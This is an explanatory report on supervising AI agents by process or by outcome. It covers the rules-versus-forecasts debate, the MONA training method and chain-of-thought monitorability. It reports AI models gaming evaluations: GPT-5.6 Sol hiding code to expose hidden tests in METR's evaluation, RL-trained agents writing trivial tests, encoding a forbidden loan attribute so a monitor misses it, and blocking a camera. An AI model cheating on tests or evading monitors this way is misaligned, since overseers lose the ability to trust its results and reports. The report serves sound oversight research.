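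This is an argument about base rates. Suppose a rule gives the better result in 95 cases out of 100. A reviewer spots four of the five real exceptions, but she also sees an exception in 10% of the ordinary cases, which adds 9.5 false ones. Only 4 of the 13.5 exceptions she sees, or about 30%, are real. If mistakes in either direction are equally bad, she'd do better to follow the rule every time. But if she sees false exceptions in only 2% of ordinary cases, about 68% of the exceptions she sees are real, and she should trust her judgment. Whether Moore's "never" is right therefore depends on how accurately people can forecast the effects of a particular act, and he had no figures for that.

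Moore also limited the advice to rules that are generally useful and generally practised. He thought very few rules could be shown to be useful, and he told people to consider the effects of the act directly where no such rule exists. In the distributor's case, his argument might therefore cover night cooling but not the home-made control software.

### If effects are unknowable, so are the merits of rules

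James Lenman's paper "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000) argues against the idea that distant effects fade. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, his argument is that many actions affect who will later exist, and many trivial ones help to cause actions that do. A traffic delay can change when a couple conceives, and so which child they have. That child's whole life and descendants are then effects of the delay. So we can foresee only a tiny part of an action's effects. Lenman used this against consequentialism. He argued that if rightness depended on actual consequences, we could hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, though we plainly can.

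Lenman's argument about decision procedures is more awkward for anyone who prefers methods to forecasts. A person who can't know the effects of single acts may fall back on a rule. But if the only justification for the rule is that following it has good effects, she needs to know those effects, and they depend on the same unknown future.

*Empirical ignorance as defeating moral intuitions?* makes a similar point against rule consequentialists. In one of its examples, a parent trapped in collapsing wreckage can save a child only by crushing a stranger's toe without consent. Most people feel sure that this is allowed. But rule consequentialists think the answer depends on what would happen if society at large accepted a rule permitting it, and ordinary people don't know that.

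The paper considers the reply that our society may have converged on the rules with the best consequences. Even if it has, that alone gives nobody a reason to believe it. In the paper's comparison, I could be uniquely well adapted to my evolutionary niche without being justified in thinking so. To be justified, the belief about our rules would need something like a reliable process behind it.

There is such a process for some methods. If a cold store's fish thaw, its operators find out within days and change what they do. The fact that cold stores have run their cooling at night for years is therefore good evidence that the practice keeps fish frozen, but poor evidence about harms that are slow or fall on other people. Refrigeration engineers used CFC gases for some forty years before chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could damage the ozone layer, and throughout that time the method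 would have passed any conformity test.

Several philosophers think Lenman's worry is overstated. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) accepts that nobody can predict long-term consequences, but recommends treating the unforeseeable ones as cancelling out. It concedes that this principle has no independent defence, but argues that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether. An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that high but invisible stakes don't undermine ordinary judgments of expected value. *Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen, 2020) defends simple decision procedures for people who cannot know the long-run effects of their actions.

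If these replies succeed, they support relying on forecasts as much as relying on rules. A reviewer who may ignore the year 2200 when she trusts a precedent may also ignore it when she estimates the temperature of the fish. So our ignorance of the far future isn't a reason to prefer method audits. Moore's point about base rates still holds, because a large number of past cases can be a better guide than one person's judgment of the present case. This is a good reason to prefer the conformity test when there are many past cases, their results are known, and conditions haven't changed much.

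### Three senses of humanlike

Proposals to restrict AI often call for methods that are *humanlike* as well as approved. "Humanlike" could refer to the kind of action, the reasons for it, or its scale and speed. Arbital illustrates humanlike action with a video game in which an AI watches human players run around and then controls a character that has to move a box across a room. The AI acts in a humanlike way if it keeps the character on the ground, as the players did, even though the character can fly.

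Here is how three awkward proposals from the energy agent would fare:

| Proposal | Kind of action | Reasons | Scale and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email suppliers for a quote, a million times | Ordinary | Ordinary | Beyond any person |
| Take forty ordinary steps that turn the firm into an electricity trader | Ordinary at each step | Ordinary at each step, odd for a fish distributor overall | Ordinary |
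| Find leaking doors from a year of minute-by-minute temperatures | Unfamiliar | Ordinary | Beyond most people |

A reviewer who checks the million emails one at a time will approve every one, but if each takes a minute to read, together they take nearly 17,000 hours of other people's time. Speed also matters. A person sending one email a minute would need about eight working years to send them all, and would get the first complaints on the first day. That slowness was a safeguard in every earlier case, though nobody would have listed it as part of the method. Scale is easy to check, because a program can count emails and the firm can set a limit.

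The forty-step plan is harder to judge. The agent opens an account with a broker, buys electricity for the winter, borrows against the stock to pay the deposit, sells the surplus, and repeats. Businesses do each of these things every week, but by step 40 the firm's survival depends on the price of electricity. A record of approved steps can't cover such combinations, because even 100 approved kinds of step can make 10⁸⁰ different forty-step sequences. The plan would look very strange if the reviewer compared it as a whole with plans that other distributors have carried out, but she would need an honest description of the whole plan to do this. Once she has worked out that it amounts to a large bet on electricity prices, she has done much of the work of predicting its outcome.

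The leaking doors present the opposite problem. No building manager reads half a million temperature readings and matches the dips to the delivery log, so a strict conformity test would reject the idea or send it for review. But the step only reads data that the firm already has, so it clearly won't thaw the fish. The consequence test is easier to apply here than the conformity test. A sensible reviewer would first ask whether an unfamiliar step can change anything.

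Some useful methods are unfamiliar and hard to explain. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo. The move was effective, but people could not understand the reasons for it, and experts commenting on AlphaGo's style said their own teachers would have punished them for playing that way. The move was legal, so a reviewer who required only legitimate moves would have allowed it, but one who required humanlike moves would have rejected it. Byrnes expects that ruling out such actions would make an AI considerably less useful.

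Reasons are usually the hardest of the three to check, even when the action is mundane. Byrnes imagines an AI designing an aeroplane that proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. Engineers send emails like that all the time, but to judge whether this one serves a purpose, an auditor would need to understand the state of the design, a good deal of aerospace engineering and some metallurgy. In the extreme case, he says, she would be redoing the project. In another of his examples, an AI says it is uncertain about a rule on laser safety and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can check whether *she* would be uncertain, but she can't tell from that whether the AI is, or whether it gave that reason because auditors tend to accept it.

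### When the verdict on method changes the measurement

A method can be humanlike without being legitimate, as when a student uses an answer key found in the teacher's desk. Whether evaluators count an AI's shortcut as cheating can greatly affect how capable the AI appears, as a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

METR (2026), which evaluates frontier AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6's *50% time horizon*. This is the time a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

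METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. This tests whether a method conforms to the task's rules. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR planned to run on its final answer. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

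The estimate depends on what METR does with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Every row covers the same runs, but the highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

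None of the treatments is obviously correct. If METR counts a cheating run as a failure, it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly but found an easier way. If it counts the run as a success, it credits the model with solving a problem that the model avoided. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, which is why that interval is so wide.

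METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, drawing on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

In this case, METR had to audit the model's method to measure the outcome. The automatic scorer could show that a submission had passed, but METR couldn't interpret the pass until it had judged how the model got it. This weakens the idea that a firm can measure results instead of auditing methods. It also shows that a clear rule about method may have consequences for a measurement that are hard to settle, since METR could say what counted as cheating but still couldn't say how capable the model was.

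### How far down the method goes

A reviewer who has a rule and a record still has to decide what counts as a step. Byrnes describes an AI asked to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors some cars use to detect their surroundings. It thinks, then prints that step 1 is to list the existing technical approaches. It thinks again, then prints that step 1.1 is to search the papers and patents. The process looks orderly to someone who reads only the printed lines, but each line is also "the outcome of a black-box process", the thinking that came before it. Byrnes says it is "almost a shell game" to call such a system process-based.

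He takes an extreme case from a version of process supervision that he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. The AI thinks for five hours, with its thoughts hidden, and then proposes to send one email. This still counts as supervising the process if the AI had no contact with people or the internet during those hours. The reviewer approves or rejects the email, which is both the outcome of the five hours and a step in the larger project. On this view, "process" just refers to the level of detail at which the reviewer stops checking.

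Nobody audits human colleagues' thoughts before they send an email either. But the track record of human emails reflects how people think, including which tricks they tend to come up with in five hours. An agent might instead compare a million drafts for their effect on the reader and send the most effective one. Even if that email matched one from last year word for word, the reviewer could learn less about it from the track record, because a different kind of search produced it.

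One reply is to limit how much hidden computation can happen between visible steps. Byrnes is open to this, and thinks Ought's version of process supervision may depend on it. A language model can do only so much computation in one pass through its network before it produces the next piece of text, and that may be too little to devise and carry out a dangerous plan. He would worry less about one pass through GPT-4 than about an AI with an hour, a giant scratchpad and an offline copy of the internet, and even less about one pass through the older GPT-2, but he can't say where on that scale the danger begins.

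If an AI can do very little hidden thinking between steps, Byrnes stops worrying that it will suddenly turn on its users, but he also doubts that it can do much useful work. This trade-off looks less severe for today's reasoning models, which are clearly useful and do much of their deliberation in writing. A long stretch of their thought can consist of many short hidden steps with text in between. Byrnes was thinking of a different design, closer to how brains learn, and warned that his conclusions might not carry over to language models.

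So the reply narrows the gap, as long as the written text reflects the thinking that mattered. But the text also gives the reviewer more to read. If the agent writes a note for each minute of its five hours of thought, and each note takes a minute to check, she will spend five hours auditing a single email.

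## Judging each step before its effects are seen

A reviewer who can't take in a forty-step plan could instead stop the agent before each step and decide only whether to allow that step. Byrnes's worry that a step can conceal hours of thought applies here too. But if she and the agent have agreed on what counts as a step, the approach works as long as she can tell a good step from a bad one by looking at it and what came before it. She usually can in mathematics, which was the subject of all the early experiments.

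### Steps and answers in mathematics

In these experiments a language model writes out a solution line by line. Outcome feedback marks the final answer, and process feedback marks each line. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tracked both wrong final answers and mistakes in the reasoning, which they call trace error. Outcome feedback was enough to get the answers right, and it needed fewer labels. Process feedback, or something that approximated it, helped to get the reasoning right as well. Their rule of thumb is to use outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. The distributor has no such measure for its energy plan, so the rule would favour process feedback, though the rule comes from problems where a marker can check every line.

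*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of training reward models, which are models that score solutions. The models trained on the same solutions, between 1 and 200 per problem, but learned from either a verdict on each step, a single verdict on the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. A larger reward model supplied the first two kinds of verdict. The models trained on step verdicts did best at every amount of data. Whole-solution verdicts also beat checking the final answer, which gives full credit to solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues grant that their dataset arguably exaggerates this weakness. *TextualVerifier* (2025) reports that they achieved 78.2% accuracy on MATH, a set of competition-level problems, with process supervision, which means training on step verdicts.

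Collecting verdicts on individual steps takes a lot of work. PRM800K, the main human-labelled collection, covers 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, or about eleven judgments per solution (Fan, Ye and colleagues, *AgentProcessBench*, 2026). By contrast, once somebody has written down the correct final answer, a computer can check a solution's answer without any human judgment.

But each of those judgments is fairly easy, for reasons specific to mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a model has to work out 0 raised to the power of 5^6431564. The model reasons that any positive integer raised to the power of 0 is 1, so the answer must be 1. A checker can see the mistake without computing the exponent, because the rule is true only when 0 is the exponent, and here 0 is the base.

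A valid line in a proof stays valid whatever happens later, and a mistake does no harm before someone crosses it out. If every line is valid and none is missing, the answer is correct, so someone who audits a complete proof doesn't have to predict whether its answer is correct.

The same paper makes this precise. Suppose a checking model reads a solution, writes out its thoughts, and then says whether the final answer is right. Let $D$ be whether the answer really is right, $Y$ the true verdict on each step, $R$ what the model can tell before it starts writing, $Z$ its written thoughts, and $P_e$ how often its verdict on the answer is wrong. Then

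$$I(Z;Y\mid R)\;\ge\;H(D\mid R)\;-\;H_b(P_e)\;-\;H(D\mid Y,R)$$

The left side is how much the model's thoughts reveal about which steps are correct. On the right, $H$ measures uncertainty, so the first term is how hard the answer is to judge at a glance. The second term allows for the model's mistakes, with $H_b$ being the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when you know which steps are correct. In mathematics this is close to zero, so a model that judges hard answers well must have worked out a good deal about which steps are correct.

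Fan, Cong and colleagues confirmed this by training a small model on 3,200 solutions and rewarding it only for correctly judging the final answer. On ProcessBench, a standard test, its score for finding the first wrong step rose from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100.

### Steps and outcomes for agents

The same training helped much less when the model checked agents that search the web, call software functions or deal with customers. The share of runs in which it correctly located the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The scores for agents and mathematics aren't directly comparable, but Fan, Cong and colleagues also found that improvements in judging outcomes carried over to judging steps less well for agents than for mathematics. They suggest that this is because agents often fail through missing actions, insufficient evidence or unproductive exploration, even when no step is clearly invalid.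 They did not count how many failures this explains.

Suppose the energy agent's plan replaces the control software but doesn't mention keeping a copy of the old version. The reviewer could check all forty steps and find nothing to reject, because the fault is a missing step. To notice the omission, she has to imagine the new software failing on a hot afternoon, which means forecasting.

The labels in *AgentProcessBench* show that steps and outcomes are only loosely related. People labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or incorrect, where "neutral" covers reasonable exploration that achieves little.

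| Type of task | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 25.5% | 64.6% | 14.0% |
| Web research (GAIA) | 27.1% | 62.6% | 12.4% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL) | 64.3% | 31.9% | 3.8% |
| Customer service (τ²-Bench) | 47.3% | 48.0% | 8.0% |

Nearly two thirds of the steps in failed function-calling runs were correct. But incorrect steps were about five to eight times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, so they are a useful warning. Part of this gap comes from a labelling rule that also counts every later step that depends on a mistake as incorrect.

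The share of correct steps can also mislead. The weakest model in the study had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up on difficult tasks before it could make many mistakes. The labellers also had advantages that the distributor's reviewer would lack. They saw finished runs and, because the harder tasks had proved ambiguous in pilot studies, they could consult official solutions and labels suggested by three AI models. With this help, two people labelling independently agreed on 89.1% of steps. This agreement is encouraging for audits of finished runs, but it is little evidence of how well people judge a step before they know what it did.

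Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team goes further in *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test for models that evaluate computer-using agents. The team calls the correctness of steps and the success of runs "orthogonal", and deliberately labelled bad steps in successful runs and good steps in failed ones. This was a premise of the labelling, not something the team measured, and it fits badly with the team's own definition of a correct step. An action is correct if it makes the run more likely to succeed. Write $V_t$ for the probability of success after step $t$ of a run with $n$ steps. Then the changes over the whole run add up to

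$$(V_1-V_0)+(V_2-V_1)+\dots+(V_n-V_{n-1})=V_n-V_0$$

In a successful run, $V_n$ is 1, so the gains must outweigh the losses, and steps and outcomes can't be statistically independent. But we may learn very little from *counting* good steps, since an agent can fill in twenty spreadsheet cells correctly and then close the file without saving.

The definition also requires the labeller to estimate how a step changes the chance of success before calling it correct, so the labeller is judging likely consequences even though the label looks like a judgment of method. The team was especially interested in actions that do serious harm but look reasonable, which are the bad actions a reviewer reading step by step would be most likely to approve.

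*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise notes that an agent's action, unlike a line of mathematics, is often hard to call right or wrong on its own, so its correctness has to be estimated from how the run ends. The paper proposes avoiding this estimate by giving each step a contract that a program can check, based on the step's declared output type. Such a check can be exhaustive when it concerns structure. It could confirm that step 31 of the energy plan contains a price and an end date, but not that the price is good.

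### MONA

One way to deal with this is to accept that judging a step means judging what it will lead to, and to control how an agent's training uses that judgment. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two coordinated steps.

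Suppose the distributor rewards its agent for savings measured against the first month's bill. The agent could run the compressors hard that month so that normal bills afterwards look like savings. Neither the expensive month nor the normal months would earn much reward on their own.

Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) encourages this. In situation $s_i$, it trains the agent to choose the action

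$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Big(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\,r_{i+1}+\gamma^2 r_{i+2}+\dots+\gamma^{T-i}r_T\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, $r(s_i,a)$ is the reward for the action, $r_{i+1}$ to $r_T$ are the rewards for the later steps up to the last step $T$, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The sum contains everything the agent expects to earn afterwards, so a poor step is worthwhile if it sets up a large reward later. A *myopic* agent ignores the sum:

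$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\; r(s_i,a)$$

Such an agent has no reason to inflate the first month's bill, but no reason to invest in anything either. MONA adds a second reward, in which an overseer estimates how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\left(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\right)$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$ and the approval is $r^A$. With invented figures, and later rewards counted in full, the agent's opening move might look like this:

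| Opening move | Reward now | Rewards later | Approval | Ordinary RL | Myopic | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the compressors hard in month one | −1 | 10 | 0 | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the old lights | −2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

The ordinary RL agent picks the compressor trick, the myopic agent does nothing, and the MONA agent replaces the lights. Under MONA, the overseer doesn't need to have thought of the trick, as long as she sees no benefit in running the compressors hard. To stop the trick under ordinary RL, she would have to notice it and deduct more than 6 points.

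Rewarding each step for looking good isn't enough. The process reward described earlier, $P = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_T$, adds up the scores for the whole run, so an agent trained to maximise it can still accept a low score early on to earn higher scores later.

MONA aims to keep an RL agent to strategies that human experts can understand, which Farquhar and colleagues picture as the area lit by a spotlight. AlphaGo's move 37 shows that RL agents will go outside that area. Research on scalable oversight aims instead to widen the spotlight by helping people judge AI systems more capable than themselves.

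The paper's main theorem identifies the parts of the future that training gives an agent a reason to influence. An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if it could get more reward by controlling that variable directly. In a diagram of causes and effects, this means a path runs from the agent's action, through the variable, to some reward that counts in choosing the action. Under ordinary RL, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA, they run only through the state the action immediately affects, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof is short because the MONA objective excludes later rewards, so no such path can end at them.

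The agent still seeks approval, so it has an incentive to make the overseer think an action is more useful than it is. If it could persuade her that running the compressors hard was a necessary calibration worth 4 points, it would prefer running them hard to replacing the lights. But it no longer has an incentive to use one step to set up higher approval for a later one.

### The experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary RL with MONA in three small environments. Both methods received the same rewards, including those for individual steps, but only ordinary RL carried rewards from the end of the run back to earlier steps.

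In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The reward for the tests depends mainly on whether they are valid and correct, but not on whether they cover the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary RL was cheating heavily. For a problem that asked it to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged. Every test was correct and the program passed them all. The agent trained with MONA just sorted the list. It earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. (The prompt had told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that it would have room to improve.)

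In the second environment, the same model summarises a simulated loan application and then decides on it using only the summary. The decision should not depend on a certain personal characteristic, and a monitor penalises summaries that mention it. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to convey the characteristic in ways the monitor missed. The agent trained with MONA did not, and its decisions were about as accurate as they could be without that information. The method audit clearly failed here, because the monitor read everything both agents wrote and found almost nothing to penalise in either case.

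The third environment is a grid of sixteen squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns a point for each box it pushes into the hole, but the camera ends the run when it sees the first one go in. The designers want the agent to push in only one box. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then pushes in both. The MONA agent, which looks one step ahead, didn't learn to do this. This agent was a simple table of values, not a language model, so the paper has no language-model experiment with more than two steps.

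A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The team had expected the agents to learn to collude under ordinary RL but not under MONA, and the agents never settled into collusion with either method.

MONA didn't need perfect approval. In the programming environment, the approval ignored coverage entirely, and MONA still produced a better programmer. In the grid, the researchers added random noise to the approval. With heavy noise, the agent had to look more than one step ahead to do the task well, but there was still a planning horizon at which it did so without cheating. This tested only random errors, which tend to cancel out. A human overseer's errors may be systematic, for instance if she always underrates the risks of new software.

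Letting approval depend on results brought the problem back. In the loan environment, the researchers gave the agent's summary to a separate, frozen copy of the model, which made the decision, and they used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to get the forbidden information past the monitor again, this time to influence the frozen model. It could not coordinate with its own future decisions, but it could still learn which summaries led to higher approval.

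### The forecast inside the approval

The overseer therefore can't wait to see what a step does, or try out the rest of the plan and score the result. She has to estimate how useful the step will be. In the theoretical part of *MONA*, the approval is explicitly a forecast:

$$r^A(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[V_\pi(s_{i+1})\right]$$

Here $V_\pi$ is the total reward that some policy $\pi$ would earn from the next situation onward. The approval in the grid experiments was calculated this way, using a policy that did the task as intended. So MONA replaces observed outcomes with predicted ones. Someone who supervised steps to avoid forecasting outcomes would still have to make a forecast for every step, or train a model to do so.

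The paper lists several ways to make the forecast. In the most restrictive, the overseer works out how she would finish the task herself and approves an action only if it would help her do so. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for her to estimate the action's value assuming that the agent carries on, because evaluating a plan is easier than producing one. Their reason is a version of the claim this report examines, but they state it as an expectation and don't measure how hard it is to evaluate or produce plans.

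The overseer could also ask better forecasters, such as a research team or a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. But better forecasts of the *reward* can make things worse. In the loan environment, traders might notice the hidden information, correctly predict that the agent will score well, and bid the approval up. The overseer would then reward the agent for using the hidden information without knowing it had done so. She needs a forecast of whether the step will do what she wants, from someone who understands why.

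MONA makes a missed danger matter less. In the earlier terms for the verification burden, it should lower $p$, the share of plans that are bad, rather than $m$, the share of bad plans that a reviewer passes. An ordinary agent searches through long plans for whatever scores best, and may find the few harmful ones that look familiar. A MONA agent has no incentive to search for combinations of steps whose payoff the overseer can't foresee. The overseer can therefore overlook many strange plans without teaching the agent to pursue them, though her forecast has to be right about the steps she rewards.

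MONA is also a training method, and the distributor might buy an agent that someone else has trained. The distributor's reviewer would then still have to check the agent's plans, and would benefit from MONA only if the developer's overseer had similar ideas about what makes a step useful.

### What the restriction costs

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could cheat on its second turn by looking up the expected outputs and writing them directly into the program. Farquhar and colleagues think such hacks are often easier to detect, if designers keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately. For the distributor, signing the three-year contract is one step, and breaking it into smaller ones would require more forecasts without making electricity prices any easier to predict. MONA also doesn't guarantee good behaviour over many steps,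 because an agent may stumble on a hack by accident or have tendencies from elsewhere in its training.

MONA also gives up good strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues say AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the move's value surprised people. In 2025 they did not recommend training existing systems with MONA, because they judged the dangers from those systems too limited to justify this loss. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, and saw MONA as preparation for far more capable AI.

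Byrnes thinks the loss could make the whole approach fail. His *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* analysed essentially the same design in 2023, and he later added MONA to the title. He accepts that the design solves the narrow problem of accidentally rewarding an AI for small, unnoticed grabs for power. But he expects that by the time AI is powerful enough for safety to matter most, an AI trained this way may be unable to do anything significant.

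Byrnes's argument starts from how odd such an agent would be. It cares only about how its next step would look to an auditor who inspected that step before it took effect, whereas even a lazy employee knows that she will meet her boss next week and have to live with what her emails cause. The agent cares about consequences only to the extent that the auditor can anticipate them. The audits have to supply all the direction, because the agent isn't trying to finish the project.

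Byrnes says the auditor must in principle be able to pick out the one proposal that advances the project from a thousand or a million that look much like it. She hasn't done the work so far, so she lacks the understanding the agent has built up. He therefore expects the project to go worse than if she had done it herself, unless each audit repeats much of the project. Steps that gather information are the hardest to audit, because their value depends on what the agent doesn't know, which the auditor can't see.

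*MONA* has a theorem that seems to contradict this. If the approval equals the value of letting an expert finish the task, an agent that optimises perfectly will do at least as well as the expert. This is because the agent picks the best next action assuming the expert takes over afterwards, and it can always pick the expert's own action. But the theorem assumes that the overseer knows the exact value of every situation the agent may reach, and Byrnes objects that she won't. The disagreement is about how good the overseer's forecasts can be and how much work they would take. The same uncertainty affects the comparison of methods and outcomes.

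Byrnes's warning about language models applies to this argument too, and he allows that the loss could be zero or negative for the systems of 2023. A later experiment gives some support to his point about information. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, trained small models to identify a hidden answer by choosing which tools to consult, with a penalty for each use. Models rewarded for the final answer came close to the best possible plan. When the reward for each step counted only that step's immediate progress, the models behaved like a rule that looks one query ahead.

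They prove that step rewards are safe in this respect exactly when, at every point, the actions that maximise them also maximise the final outcome. As they gave each step more credit for later progress, the models moved towards optimal planning. In their test cases, the condition held everywhere only once a step received between 90% and 95% of the credit for progress one step later, with the share shrinking for each further step. This suggests that a small bias towards visible progress could make an agent gather information badly, though it isn't a test of MONA, whose overseer could supply the missing foresight through approval.

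In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing the perfect overseer in the grid world with a learned one. The learned overseer consists of two models, one that predicts whether an action will lead to the intended behaviour and one that predicts whether it will lead to cheating. The approval an action receives is the difference between the two predictions.

| Training in the grid world | Runs with cheating | Runs with the intended behaviour |
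|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original paper, so they are not an independent replication. The third comes from a short pilot run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. Heath attributes the low score to too little training, and found no sign that cheating had returned. But an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The learned overseer also has to be trained on examples of cheating that someone can recognise, and MONA was attractive mainly because it didn't require anyone to recognise cheating.

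## Whether a reasoning trace shows the method that was used

An overseer who approves or rejects each step, as in MONA, can usually read the agent's written reasons, and so can the distributor's reviewer. Both need to know whether those are the real reasons, because a method audit requires an accurate record of the method.

After a run, the reviewer may have an action log, a reasoning trace and a final report. The action log lists what the agent did, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the replies it got. Software outside the agent normally writes this log, so the agent can't easily leave anything out. The reasoning trace contains the reasons the agent wrote down as it worked. The final report is what the agent tells the firm when it has finished.

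These records can conflict. Suppose the log shows that the agent installed its own control software after a single ten-minute test. The agent wrote in its trace that the old software couldn't respond to hourly prices, and in its final report that the new software had been thoroughly tested. The log shows that the agent exaggerated the testing in its report, but not why it replaced the software. It may have done so because of hourly prices, or because its training rewarded runs that produced a lot of code.

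### Three properties of a trace

*Legibility* is how well a reader can follow a trace. *Faithfulness* is how closely the trace matches what actually produced the action or answer. *Monitorability* is how well a reader can use the trace to detect a particular kind of behaviour. A trace can have any one of these properties without the other two. In the invented examples below, an agent chooses an electricity supplier, and a reviewer wants to know whether an advertisement influenced the choice.

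| The agent's trace | Legible | Faithful | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear comparison of prices that omits the advertisement, which decided the matter | Yes | No | No |
| A private shorthand that accurately records the advertisement's influence, but that nobody can decode | No | Yes | No |
| Meaningless text that plays no part in the decision, but appears only when an advertisement has swayed the agent | No | No | Yes |

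In the last example, a program that flags meaningless text would catch every case without understanding any of them.

Monitorability depends on who is reading and what they are looking for. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, count a behaviour as monitorable only if a monitor detects it better than a simple baseline does on held-out cases. In one of their studies, some prompts contained a hint attributed to an authority, and a monitor correctly separated the answers that the hint had changed from those it hadn't. But a baseline rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the trace may have contributed nothing.

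### How well a weaker reader can follow

An auditor will often know less about the task than the agent does, so it matters whether a weaker reader can follow the trace. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using 84,396 traces from 12 openly available reasoning models. The models had answered questions from datasets of competition mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA) and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests (LSAT).

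The researchers cut each trace off at many different points and asked a much smaller model to carry on from there. If a trace sets out its steps clearly, the small model should start getting the answer right well before the end. Their main measure, *transfer utility*, is the small model's average accuracy across the cut-off points. In simplified notation,

$$U=\frac{1}{50}\big(a_2+a_4+a_6+\dots+a_{100}\big)$$

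where $a_x$ is the share of correct answers when the small model has seen the first $x$ per cent of the trace. To take a cruder version with five cut-off points, suppose the small model fails after 20% and 40% of a trace but succeeds after 60%, 80% and 100%. The trace then scores 0.6.

Here are five of the 12 models:

| Model | Accuracy on the tasks | Rank for transfer utility | Rank for short traces |
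|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came 11th of 12 for transfer utility. This is some evidence against the idea that better models will also be easier to audit, but the overall correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was weak (−0.39), and Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 did well on both. GPT-OSS-120B also came fifth on a second measure, which is higher when useful information is spread evenly through the trace.

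A fuller trace also increases $c$, the burden of running the check, but may reduce mistakes. OpenReasoning-32B wrote an average of 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words) per trace, over eight times as many as Gemma-3-12B. Length doesn't explain the whole result, though, because the correlation with accuracy was almost the same after the researchers controlled for length.

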